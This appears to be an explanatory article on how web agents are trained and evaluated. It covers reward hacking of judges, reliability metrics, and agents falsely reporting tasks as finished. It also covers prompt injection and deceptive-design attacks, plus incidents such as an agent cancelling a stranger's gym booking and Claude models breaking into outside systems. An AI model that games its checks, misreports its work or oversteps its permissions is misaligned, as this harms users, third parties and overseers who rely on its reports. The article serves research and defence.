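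Researchers are now trying to predict when training produces reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis by analysing a simple mathematical model. Working out what the judge rewards helps an agent on every website it trains on, while a trick specific to one website is of little use on the others.

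If this is right, web-agent developers face a trade-off, because varied tasks also helped Bai and colleagues' agent on unfamiliar websites. But neither browser case required reward-seeking. A 4-billion-parameter agent could learn to fool its judge through a habit that happened to be rewarded, much like the boat agent. For small web agents, faults in the site and the check are the more immediate problem.

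### Resetting sites and limiting permissions

Resetting a self-hosted site after every attempt would have protected the later agents on WorkArena. But the first agent would still have been rewarded for editing the homepage, so it would have kept learning to do it. On live websites, running each attempt in a separate browser can't undo changes the site has saved.

Limiting an agent's permissions removes opportunities to cheat. Vattikonda and colleagues recommend a tighter sandbox that leaves the agent enough access to explore and finish its tasks but prevents permanent changes to the whole site. The best measurements come from Thaman's command-line tasks. In one of them, o3 had to extract certain records from a large log, but it found a file of precomputed answers in a neighbouring folder and copied those instead. When Thaman removed access to the folder, o3 extracted the records from the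 log.

Restricting file access reduced shortcuts by 37% on its own, and protecting the grading process reduced them by 42%. Combining these measures with randomised intermediate results and explicit checks on each step lowered the shortcut rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), so the models could usually do the work without cheating. For a web agent, similar measures would block access to answer keys, checking scripts and administrative pages.

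Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't teach it to avoid shortcuts, however. An agent that has practised only with a limited account has had no reason to learn restraint, and might misuse a more powerful account later. Some tasks, such as managing a store, also require broad permissions.

### Checking the whole result

A broader check would compare the site's stored data before and after each attempt. If the task is to order one laptop, the attempt should add one order with the right product and quantity and leave the homepage and other orders unchanged. Thaman's benchmark scores correctness and shortcuts separately, because an agent can produce the right answer in an unacceptable way. A web developer could do the same and give the reward only if the attempt passes both tests.

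It is difficult to decide which changes are acceptable. A normal purchase may also update the stock level, the user's recently viewed items and the site's logs, so a check that allows no other changes would fail every attempt. The developer has to list the harmless changes for each site. This comparison isn't possible on a live website, and a judge that sees only screenshots will miss any change that doesn't appear in them.

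### Adding a second judge

Requiring two judges to agree can remove many false successes. Suppose each accepts 70% of real successes and 10% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, both accept 49% of real successes and only 1% of failures. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, this raises the share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded from 64% to 92%. But about half of the real successes now receive no reward, and the benefit shrinks if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

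The agent can also learn to fool the second judge. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They used a 235-billion-parameter judge to penalise suspected cheating. Most training runs still ended with the model cheating, and two features that made the judge more likely to miss the cheating became more common. The share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%.

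Wong and colleagues also simulated judges that made random mistakes. Those that were right only 70% or 90% of the time worked as well as or better than real judges that were at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes give the model no pattern to exploit. A developer should therefore choose a second judge that makes different mistakes from the first, for example by giving it the site's data instead of the agent's account. Including easier problems also reduced cheating, presumably because honest attempts earned more reward.

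Two other methods change how training uses a judge's verdict:

- Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let the model learn from detected cheating, but store that learning in a separate set of weights. They delete these weights after training. This also prevented some cheating that the judge couldn't detect, though they have tested it only on small models with simple judges.
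- Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the investigators learned to exaggerate their findings. Asking the judge to compare two investigations worked better.

A judge that compares attempts would be easy to add to GRPO, which already collects several attempts at the same task. But if all of them fail, the judge would still rank one above the others, and training would reinforce a failed attempt.

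### Reviewing attempts by hand

A person reviewing attempts can notice a shortcut that the judge's instructions don't mention. Recent attempts that earned a reward are the most useful to review, because any successful reward hacking will be among them. If 10% of rewarded attempts are false successes, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are, the developer needs a sample of about 300 for a similar chance.

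Thaman reviewed 50 runs that the benchmark had flagged as shortcuts and 50 that it hadn't. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained a shortcut. With only 50 unflagged runs reviewed, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

These human verdicts are best kept out of the reward. An agent trained on them may learn to produce attempts that look right to the reviewers, and the verdicts would then no longer be an independent measure of whether the agent is improving. Reviewers also need more than screenshots, because the final page of a hardware order could look normal even if the agent has changed the homepage for everyone else.

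## Measuring reliability on live websites

Even if the success check is accurate, a user can't tell from an average success rate whether an agent will complete the same task every time. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks scores 50%, and so does one that solves each task half the time. A user could trust the first agent with a weekly grocery order, if that is among the tasks it solves, but would have to supervise the second every week.

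### Counting successes over repeated attempts

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) runs each task several times and sorts the tasks into those the agent always, sometimes or never solves. Researchers summarise repeated runs with three numbers. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, they are:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Four attempts at $p$ = 67% |
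|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | one attempt succeeds | $p$ | 67% |
| pass@k | at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds | $1-(1-p)^k$ | 98.8% |
| pass^k | all $k$ attempts succeed | $p^k$ | 20% |

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks, traces pass@k to research on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench. In programming, a high pass@k is useful because a developer can run the tests and keep a program that passes. On a live website, extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one and the failed ones did no damage. For example, pass@4 counts a shopping task as a success even if the agent orders the wrong item in three attempts and the right one in the fourth.

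Similar arithmetic applies to the steps within an attempt. If every step has to go right, and each does so with probability $q$, an attempt of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $q^n$:

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 46% | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 97% |

In a 15-step task, cutting the error rate per step from 5% to 1% nearly doubles the success rate. This calculation ignores mistakes that the agent corrects, and it wrongly assumes that the steps in long tasks are no harder than those in short ones.

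### Tasks that fail repeatedly

Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent scored 67% on Online-Mind2Web. If all 300 tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the agent would fail four times in a row on about four tasks. Yang and colleagues report a pass@4 above 90%, so the agent could have failed all four attempts on almost 30 tasks.

The gap suggests that some tasks are much harder for this agent than others, so their failures come in runs. But the two figures don't show how the difficulty is distributed. Both of these patterns give an average of 67% and a pass@4 of about 90%:

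- The agent never solves about 10% of the tasks and solves each of the others 74% of the time. It would then succeed four times out of four on about 27% of tasks.
- The agent always solves about half of the tasks and solves each of the others a third of the time. Its pass^4 would be about 51%.

An agent that repeatedly fails the same tasks needs new abilities or better access to certain sites, while an agent that succeeds on each task only some of the time mostly needs to become more consistent. Developers can show which kind of agent they have by publishing the number of successes on each task.

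A judge model's wrong acceptances also inflate pass@k, because one is enough to count a task as passed. If a judge accepts 10% of failed attempts, a task the agent can never do still has a 34% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. The agent may therefore fail every attempt on more tasks than the reported pass@4 suggests.

An agent's average score can stay the same between runs even when many individual tasks have different outcomes. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents operate individual parts of a page, ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks. The agent scored 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks (about 48) had a different outcome. Most of its results were still consistent, whereas about half would have changed if every task had been equally hard.

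Consistency doesn't always mean success. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test page with deliberately misleading labels on two of its buttons. The task was to save a document, but one agent began by clicking "Cancel" in all 25 of its runs, an error that retrying wouldn't fix.

A user may also need an agent to handle many different cases of one task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested this with 33 types of ServiceNow task and ten versions of each, with different records and field values. For one agent, which used tools rather than a browser, the chance of at least one success in ten versions was 33% to 55%, depending on the underlying model. It didn't complete all ten versions of any task type with any of the four models. The same measurement would suit a web agent that has to process a stream of orders.

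### How far scores fell on Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source agent Browser Use had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web to check whether such scores reflected real ability, and tested six agents on it. They started each attempt on the relevant website and instructed the agent not to use Google Search. At least two people graded each attempt, and a third settled disagreements.

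Operator scored 61.3% and Browser Use scored 30.0%. Four of the six agents scored around 30%, and three of these did slightly worse than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The tasks were harder than WebVoyager's, so the earlier WebVoyager scores weren't necessarily wrong by the full difference. But Xue and colleagues also found that WebVoyager's automatic judge often marked failed tasks as successes, mainly because it relied on false statements in the agents' final answers.

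Their own judge, WebJudge, ignores the final answer. A language model lists the requirements of the task, picks out the relevant screenshots, and decides from these and the list of actions whether the attempt succeeded. The success rates depended on which model did the judging:

| Agent | People | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
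| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

As judges, GPT-4o scored all six agents too high and o4-mini scored them too low. Two published scores can therefore differ by ten points solely because different judges were used.

Yang and colleagues' score of 67% was graded by o4-mini using an older judging method called AgentTrek. When Xue and colleagues tested AgentTrek with GPT-4o on three agents, it agreed with people on 66.9% of attempts, compared with 84.7% for WebJudge. AgentTrek may work better with o4-mini, but the 67% isn't directly comparable to scores from human graders. The improvement during training is more trustworthy, because the same method graded the agent before and after.

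The results by difficulty also test the per-step formula. Xue and colleagues call a task easy if a person needs at most five steps, medium at six to ten, and hard at eleven or more. Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* (2026), a list of scores kept by a company that rents out browsers for agents, reports that Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of easy tasks, 49.0% of medium tasks and 32.4% of hard tasks. If every step were equally reliable, a task three times as long as an easy one would have a success rate of $0.904^3$, or 74%. The medium score is well below that, so medium tasks must contain harder steps as well as more of them. For Operator, 57.7% of errors involved filters and sorting, often with a number or date from the request.

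### The best scores in late 2026, and who graded them

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen greatly since then. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists Hark Handoff first at 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 second at 97.3%. Careerflow is the benchmark's official partner for human grading, and several of its reviewers check each attempt. These are probably the best-supported scores, although the developers pay Careerflow $3,500 to grade a full set. The top two agents differ by one task out of 300, so the benchmark can no longer rank the best agents.

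Other high scores have weaker support. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller, the chief executive of Browser Use, reports a score of 97% for the company's commercial agent, graded by a judge the company built. Müller argues that judges that only look at screenshots can't follow an agent that also writes code to extract data. That criticism is fair, and the company has published its results and verdicts so that others can check them. OpenAI reported 93% for GPT-5.4 but, according to Müller, published neither its judge nor its per-task results.

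A different grader can even reverse the order of two agents. Steel lists scores that Yutori reported for three agents:

| Agent | People | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator (an earlier version) | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

The human graders put Gemini 14 points ahead of Claude, while WebJudge put it two points behind.

Independent testing hasn't kept up with developers' reported results. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 22 evaluations on Online Mind2Web, and the best result was 42.3%, for GPT-5. ByteDance reported 88.2% for UI-TARS-2 the same year. The agents were different, so grading and testing conditions explain only part of the gap. The Princeton team has since written on its Online Mind2Web page that it has paused adding new models and is focusing on measuring reliability.

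Harder tests on live websites leave more room for improvement:

- Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) covers 180 long tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol leads with 81.3 out of 100, as of 29 October. A judge model awards partial credit, so this isn't a success rate. An agent could score 80 by completing four fifths of every task and finishing none.
- ClawBench has 153 everyday tasks such as purchases, appointments and job applications. Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* gives a best score of 33.3%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model came out in February 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the figure probably understates what current agents can do.

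The same page lists a WebVoyager score of 99.19%. Agents have clearly become much better at finding things on popular websites, but there is less evidence about tasks that end in a transaction.

### What blocked pages do to a score

Access and site problems caused 51 of the 100 failures that Yang and colleagues read, and in these cases the agent was usually following a reasonable plan. When the agent's reasoning caused the failure, it typically met most of the requirements but missed one, such as the size or the price. Misplaced clicks and similar errors were more likely when the agent chained several actions before looking at the page again.

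These failures came from several versions of the agent, not from the run that officially scored 67%. That run used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. The other versions ran without it, so access problems should make up a smaller share of failures when the service is in use.

Developers who don't pay for such a service sometimes leave blocked tasks out of the score. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, and access problems cause about 31 (51%) of its 60 failures. Without those tasks, its score is 40 out of 69, or 58%. The 58% score is a better estimate of how well the agent chooses its actions, while the 40% score is closer to what a user with the same browser would experience. Both are legitimate if the developer reports them together and sets the exclusion rule beforehand. Without a rule set in advance, it is tempting to blame the website for any ambiguous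 failure.

The browser service can affect reliability as much as the model does. Browser Use's *Benchmarks* compares seven services on 100 websites. The services successfully accessed the sites on roughly 73% to 90% of visits. Browser Use ranked first, but the company chose sites its service had already accessed, which favours its own product.

### False reports of completion

Users often learn the outcome of a task from the agent's final message, so a false report can do more harm than an admitted failure. In September 2026, TechRadar wrote in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* that agents fell short "despite claiming they can" do the work. Those claims came from the companies that sell the agents, so the quote doesn't describe false reports by the agents themselves.

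*AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study by Decodo, a web-data company, that rated 45 agents on ten functions, with up to two points for each. The researchers first scored how clearly each vendor documented a function, then tested selected claims in real workflows. Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act scored highest, with 18 out of 20 points. Transactions had the lowest average, 0.43 out of 2, because agents often reached the checkout but didn't complete the purchase. Six agents got full marks for transactions, so the other 39 averaged about 0.2. Since documentation counted towards the ratings, a low mark may partly reflect poor documentation.

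Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, measured false completion directly. They built 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites and ran each one twice, once on the normal site and once with a problem added that a competent user could notice and get around. The problem might be a temporary server error, a misleading decoy, or a false message that a change had been saved. A program then checked the site's stored data, so the agent's own account didn't affect its score.

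| Agent's model | Success, normal site | Success, altered site | Share of runs declared finished that had failed, altered site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

In 75% of their failures, these agents declared the run finished when a required change was missing. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a false confirmation, and stopped without checking the order's status. A longer step limit wouldn't have helped, because the agent stopped on its own. Yin and colleagues suggest having agents reread the relevant page before they finish.

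The percentages in the last column are higher than they would be in ordinary browsing, because Yin and colleagues designed the problems to catch agents out. About one altered run in six included a false success response from the server. On the normal sites, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 28% of tasks, so even if it declared every run finished, 28% of those declarations would have been false, which is still far too many for a user who doesn't check. People coped much better with the altered sites. On a subset of 140 tasks, their success rate fell by 10.0 points on the first attempt and 5.7 on the second, while the six agents' rate fell by an average of 22.9 points on the full set.

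Smaller studies also suggest that agents' reports on their own work are unreliable. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes 160 runs in which the agents never reported a problem, even when one had undone its own work. But agents can report honestly when the failure is obvious. After the experimenter ended the session halfway through, Mistral Small noticed the login page and said so in 18 of 20 runs. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' complaints about AI agents of all kinds, and 10.3% concerned an agent that had misreported its actions. Because this is a share of complaints, it doesn't measure how often agents misreport.

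*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that an agent's status report can help with diagnosis but shouldn't be the only evidence when software can check the facts independently. For example, a developer could verify a purchase by looking for it in the account's order history.

### When websites change

A reliability figure also goes out of date. DigiRL's phone agent succeeded less often within days of training, as live websites and apps changed. *TimeWarp* (2026) tested web agents on different versions of the same websites and found that design changes can make the agents fail. Training on several versions helped, but collecting the demonstrations takes a lot of work because a new layout can make old recordings useless. The researchers therefore record high-level plans that still apply after a redesign, and use them to generate detailed demonstrations for each version.

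Pages can also change while the agent is thinking. In a test from *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), the agent had to copy a code from the screen. The code changed from 5858 to 2860 two seconds after it appeared, while the agent was still reasoning, and the agent entered the old one. Slower agents are more exposed to this on live sites, where prices and seat availability can change within seconds. Testing on a self-hosted copy that never changes by itself won't reveal the problem.

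### How to judge a reliability claim

1. **Find out what counts as a success.** A score may require the whole task or give partial credit. Evidence from the site's stored data is strongest, followed by independent human graders. A judge that trusts the agent's final answer is much weaker.
2. **Ask how many attempts the agent had at each task.** A "success rate" based on the best of four attempts is a pass@4. For unattended use, pass^k is the relevant measure.
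3. **Count the missing tasks.** Recalculate the score with every excluded task as a failure. If the result is much lower, the claim depends on the exclusions.
4. **Allow for chance.** A score of 67% on 300 tasks has a standard error of 2.7 points. Two agents near that level need to differ by almost 8 points before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, unless someone compares their results task by task. Yue, in *What LLM model should I use for Browser Use?*, goes further and dismisses single runs on the live web as meaningless, so the company repeats its benchmark several times for each model.
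5. **Look for the share of "finished" attempts that had failed.** Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly here, and the one that admits its failures needs much less checking.
6. **Check the date and the conditions.** The score applies to one version of the model, the websites as they were at the time, and a particular browser service. A user without that service should expect more blocked pages.
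7. **Test the agent on the real job, with varied cases.** Twenty successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. It takes about 300 without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.
8. **Set the minimum acceptable result before the test.** *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, and also advises against combining the measures into one score. It asks for the severity of errors alongside their frequency, because an agent that fails 2% of the time by giving up is much safer than one that fails 2% of the time by paying the wrong person.

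## Unintended actions on live websites

An unintended action is one with consequences that the user neither asked for nor would have approved, such as a payment to the wrong person. Agents can take such actions in successful attempts as well as failed ones, so a success rate doesn't show how common they are.

### Why a success reward allows side effects

Suppose the sofa task includes payment and the agent makes five attempts. In two it buys only the sofa, in two it also buys a monthly furniture-care subscription, and in one it fails. If the success check tests only whether the sofa was bought, all four successful attempts get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.5. Training then reinforces the actions that led to the subscription with the same weight as those that avoided it.

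The reward can even slightly favour the subscription. If the shop ticks that option by default, the agent needs an extra click to avoid it. Suppose the agent completes 80% of purchases when it leaves the box ticked, and the extra click goes wrong 2% of the time. Attempts that untick the box then succeed 78.4% of the time, so over many groups training favours leaving it ticked.

Practice on resettable sites adds to the problem because a reset undoes mistakes that would be irreversible on a live site. An agent that doesn't know what a button does can press it to find out. If it orders the wrong sofa, it can then order the right one and still pass a check that looks only for the right one. WebArena's check for a forum post, for instance, reads only the newest post, so it would miss a wrong one posted earlier. Resetting a self-hosted site deletes both sofa orders, but on a live site the user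 would receive both sofas.

When an agent trains on live websites, its actions have real consequences, but these are not automatically part of the reward. Yang and colleagues reward only valid replies and a favourable verdict from a judge that sees three screenshots, and the subscription may not appear in any of them. Similarly, Abrich (2026) argues formally in *Screenshots Are Not State* that no judge, however good, can verify a result from a single screenshot if the deciding record appears only on another page.

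This argument is about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. The closest case from a trained web agent is the WorkArena agent that earned its reward while changing the homepage for everyone else. *SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in agents that save successful procedures for reuse. When success is the only criterion, these agents can save unsafe steps along with useful ones. A method that also learned from failures and detected risks cut the share of unsafe saved procedures by 57.1%. This support is indirect because the method builds a library of procedures and doesn't train the model by reinforcement learning.

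Reinforcement learning could also make side effects rarer. A better agent misclicks less, and the agent Yang and colleagues trained needed fewer steps, which leaves fewer chances to do harm. A developer could test this by counting an agent's side effects before and after reinforcement learning, but the main studies of web-agent training don't include that comparison.

### The main kinds of harm

| Unintended action | Example | Can the user undo it? |
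|---|---|---|
| Wrong or extra purchase | two sofas, or a sofa and a subscription | often, by cancelling or returning it |
| Form sent with wrong data | an invented email address or bank account | only if the recipient agrees to correct it |
| Message sent | an email that the user wanted only as a draft | rarely |
| Setting changed | a private code project made public | yes, but the user has to notice first |
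| Record or booking deleted | the wrong customer's file | only if a copy exists |
| Private data disclosed | a card number typed into a form that didn't need it | no, though the user can replace the card |

The same wrong click can be trivial or serious depending on the last column, so a single count of errors isn't very informative. A wrong click can also harm someone other than the user, and that person may never learn that an agent was involved.

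### Harm from ordinary requests

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) looks for harmless requests that lead computer-use agents to do damage. These agents operate a whole desktop, not just a browser. In one example, the user wants to create an account with limited access to a computer. After a small change in the wording of the request, the agent turns on password logins for the entire machine, making it easier to break into.

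The search worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 66 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work.
2. A language model proposed harms that could plausibly occur during each task, and slightly reworded the request to make them more likely. This produced 361 reworded requests.
3. An agent carried out a request, and another model judged whether it had done harm. Simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", didn't count.
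4. If the agent had done no harm, a model revised the wording and the agent tried again, for up to ten rounds. Other models rejected any wording that was unrealistic or that asked for the harm.

The table shows the share of requests that led to harm within ten rounds. The Opus figures come from a sample of 120 requests.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
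| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The automatic judge rated the harm from Haiku's actions as high or critical for about one request in ten. For example, vague requests to clean something up led agents to delete too much.

These figures are far higher than a user should expect in everyday use, because the researchers were searching for failures. A 12% chance of harm in each round would produce a 72% chance over ten rounds. Between 69% and 86% of the successful searches needed at least one revision, so the first rewording led Haiku to do harm in at most about 23% of cases. Human reviewers confirmed only 79.5% of the harms they checked, and applying that rate would lower Haiku's 72.5% to about 58%.

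The study's filtering gives a better clue to the everyday rate. Jones and colleagues ran each original request five times with Haiku and Operator, and kept only the tasks on which the agent did no harm in any run. Judging by the number kept, Haiku did harm at least once on 8 of the 66 tasks and Operator on 10, or at least 2.4% and 3.0% of runs, before allowing for errors by the automatic judge. The tasks weren't a random sample of what people ask for, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers. But even at a rate of 1%, a user who delegates five tasks a week would have a 93% chance of at least one harmful run in a year.

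The problem occurs across models. The researchers gave seven other agents 117 human-verified wordings, three times each, without adapting the wordings to each agent. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the wordings led to harm at least once. Claude 4.6 Opus, a later model, also did harm on 70% to 80% of the requests that had produced the most severe results, though only after further rewording and with only preliminary human screening. Stronger models have come out since, and all the tasks were on a desktop, so the rates for current web agents could be quite different.

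### Completing tasks within stated rules

While completing a task, agents often break rules that users or employers have given them. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) measures this on 375 tasks in three self-hosted systems: a code-hosting site, a shop's management pages and a customer database. The tasks come with 3,057 rules in total, such as asking before deleting a customer's record, not inventing missing details, and keeping new code projects private. The agent receives the relevant rules with every page.

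The benchmark's main measure, completion under policy, counts a task only if the agent finished it without breaking a rule:

$$\mathrm{CuP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i\,\mathbf{1}[V_i = 0].$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $C_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and $V_i$ is the number of violations. Three agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% within the rules, so about 38% of completed tasks involved at least one violation.

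The two stronger agents broke rules in a larger share of their completed tasks than the weakest one did. AgentWorkflowMemory, which learns routines from earlier attempts, completed 34% of all tasks, and 20% without breaking a rule. For WorkArena-Legacy, the figures were 26% and 15%. About four in ten of each agent's completions therefore involved a violation. The weakest agent completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% without breaking a rule, so about two in ten of its completions involved a violation. Levy and colleagues attribute this smaller gap to the agent seldom getting far enough for the rules to matter, not to greater care.

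In around 70% of the violations, agents either acted without the required consent or improvised, which includes making up data. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the plain completion rate hardly changed.

All three agents used GPT-4o, an older model, and had three attempts at each task. Abrich reports a newer test with GPT-5.4 on 44 of the benchmark's tasks, in which the agent completed only two (4.5%) within the rules. The other 42 ended in a failure or a violation that the agent didn't flag. The test counts these two outcomes together and counts every finished run as a claim of success, so it doesn't show how often the newer model broke a rule while completing a task. The sample is also small, and Abrich works for a company that develops agent software.

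### Deceptive pages and instructions aimed at the agent

Web pages can also lead an agent to take a harmful action. Deceptive design uses misleading buttons, pop-ups or preselected options to get a visitor to do something they didn't intend. In what researchers call prompt injection, a page contains instructions for the agent to do something other than what the user asked. The agent reads the user's request and the page as parts of the same input, so it can mistake the page's instructions for the user's.

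Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, tested agents on pages the researchers controlled, using 187 deceptive-design tasks and 158 injection tasks. They combined six versions of open-source agent software with seven language models, and tested two commercial agents. Each task had a harmless counterpart that required the same clicks or typing. If an agent avoided the unsafe action but also failed the harmless task, the researchers excluded the result, because the agent may have been unable to operate the page.

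| Agent | Unsafe action, deceptive design | Unsafe action, injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source agents, overall | 35.3% | 33.5% |
| Claude Computer Use | 22.1% | 16.7% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 25.5% | 14.3% |

The commercial agents ran on small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the companies' strongest models may do better. The test pages were also designed to cause problems, so the table doesn't show how often users would encounter them on ordinary websites.

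Some of the unsafe actions happened on pages with no deceptive or injected text. On one course-selection page, an agent filled in a credit card number field, although choosing a course shouldn't require a card. One open-source agent took the unsafe action in 41% of deceptive-design tasks without misleading text, compared with 36% of those with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that obvious attack wording sometimes makes the model more cautious, whereas an unnecessary field looks like part of the task. Training only on task success could plausibly strengthen the habit of filling in unnecessary fields, because complete forms are more likely to be accepted. But the study compared existing agents and didn't test the effect of training.

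A model that refuses harmful requests from users may still follow harmful instructions in a web page. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 3% of the malicious user requests but took the unsafe action in 36% of the injection tasks.

The software around the model also made a large difference. With GPT-4o, the agent Agent-E resisted 84% of attacks of all kinds, and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 43%. Skyvern 2.0 was better at operating pages. When the excluded results are counted too, it took the unsafe action in about 36% of all attempts across the seven models, compared with about 12% for Agent-E. Part of Agent-E's advantage is therefore that it more often couldn't do the task.

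An agent is at particular risk of leaking private data when it can access such data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) quotes an expert who calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says that OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, has all three. Any web agent logged in to the user's email also has all three, because it can type what it has read into a form on another site.

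### Documented incidents

Web agents have made unapproved purchases outside tests. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 without his approval.

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported a more serious case. A man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book gym classes, and the agent found a way to book them much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026), the agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation and tested this by removing the person in first place.

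Andrew moved up from fourth to third in the queue. When he told the agent to reverse the change, it replied "I can't add them back", according to Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. The system did check who was making a booking, so only the removed customer could rejoin, and only at the back of the queue, according to a Chinese summary of the ABC report, 紫牛新闻's *澳洲男子让AI代订健身课程，未料AI变“黑客”踢走排位靠前顾客* (2026). The summary also says that the agent apologised and, at Andrew's request, wrote to the software provider about the flaw.

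The agent took a question about what was possible as permission to try it on a stranger. It also ran the test before checking whether it could undo the result, which works well on a site that can be reset but badly on a live one. The day after the report, the Australian government's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), called this kind of behaviour "specification gaming", in which an agent meets the stated goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted. The public evidence consists mainly of Andrew's account and his messages with the agent. The agent also used the booking system's programming interface rather than clicking through pages as a web agent would.

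Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) discussed the gym case alongside a series of disclosures that summer about agents overreaching in controlled tests, some of which reached real systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" covered four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

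Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. A web agent that has practised mostly on imitation shops could make a similar mistake at a real checkout, because it may have learned that orders have no consequences and the real page may look much the same. The two cases differ, however, in that hacking exercises are very different from shopping and the models had been told something false.

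The most serious of these cases involved Medicare, the Australian health system, which holds data on more than 27 million people. An OpenAI agent hacked it in June 2026, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026).

Incidents like these show what can go wrong but not how often, because people rarely report orders that went well and may never notice a changed setting or a disclosed address.

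### Effects on website owners

Training on live websites sends automated traffic to companies that didn't agree to take part. Yang and colleagues collected roughly 54,000 attempts of 9 to 14 steps each, or between 480,000 and 760,000 steps in total. A large retailer would hardly notice its share of this traffic, but a small site might, especially with 80 to 100 browsers running at once.

The lasting effects of training attempts on live websites may matter more than the traffic they create. With about 25 attempts per training task, an agent that succeeds at booking restaurants could make a couple of dozen reservations that nobody intended to use. Training only on tasks that look up information avoids this, but gives the agent no practice at completing a transaction.

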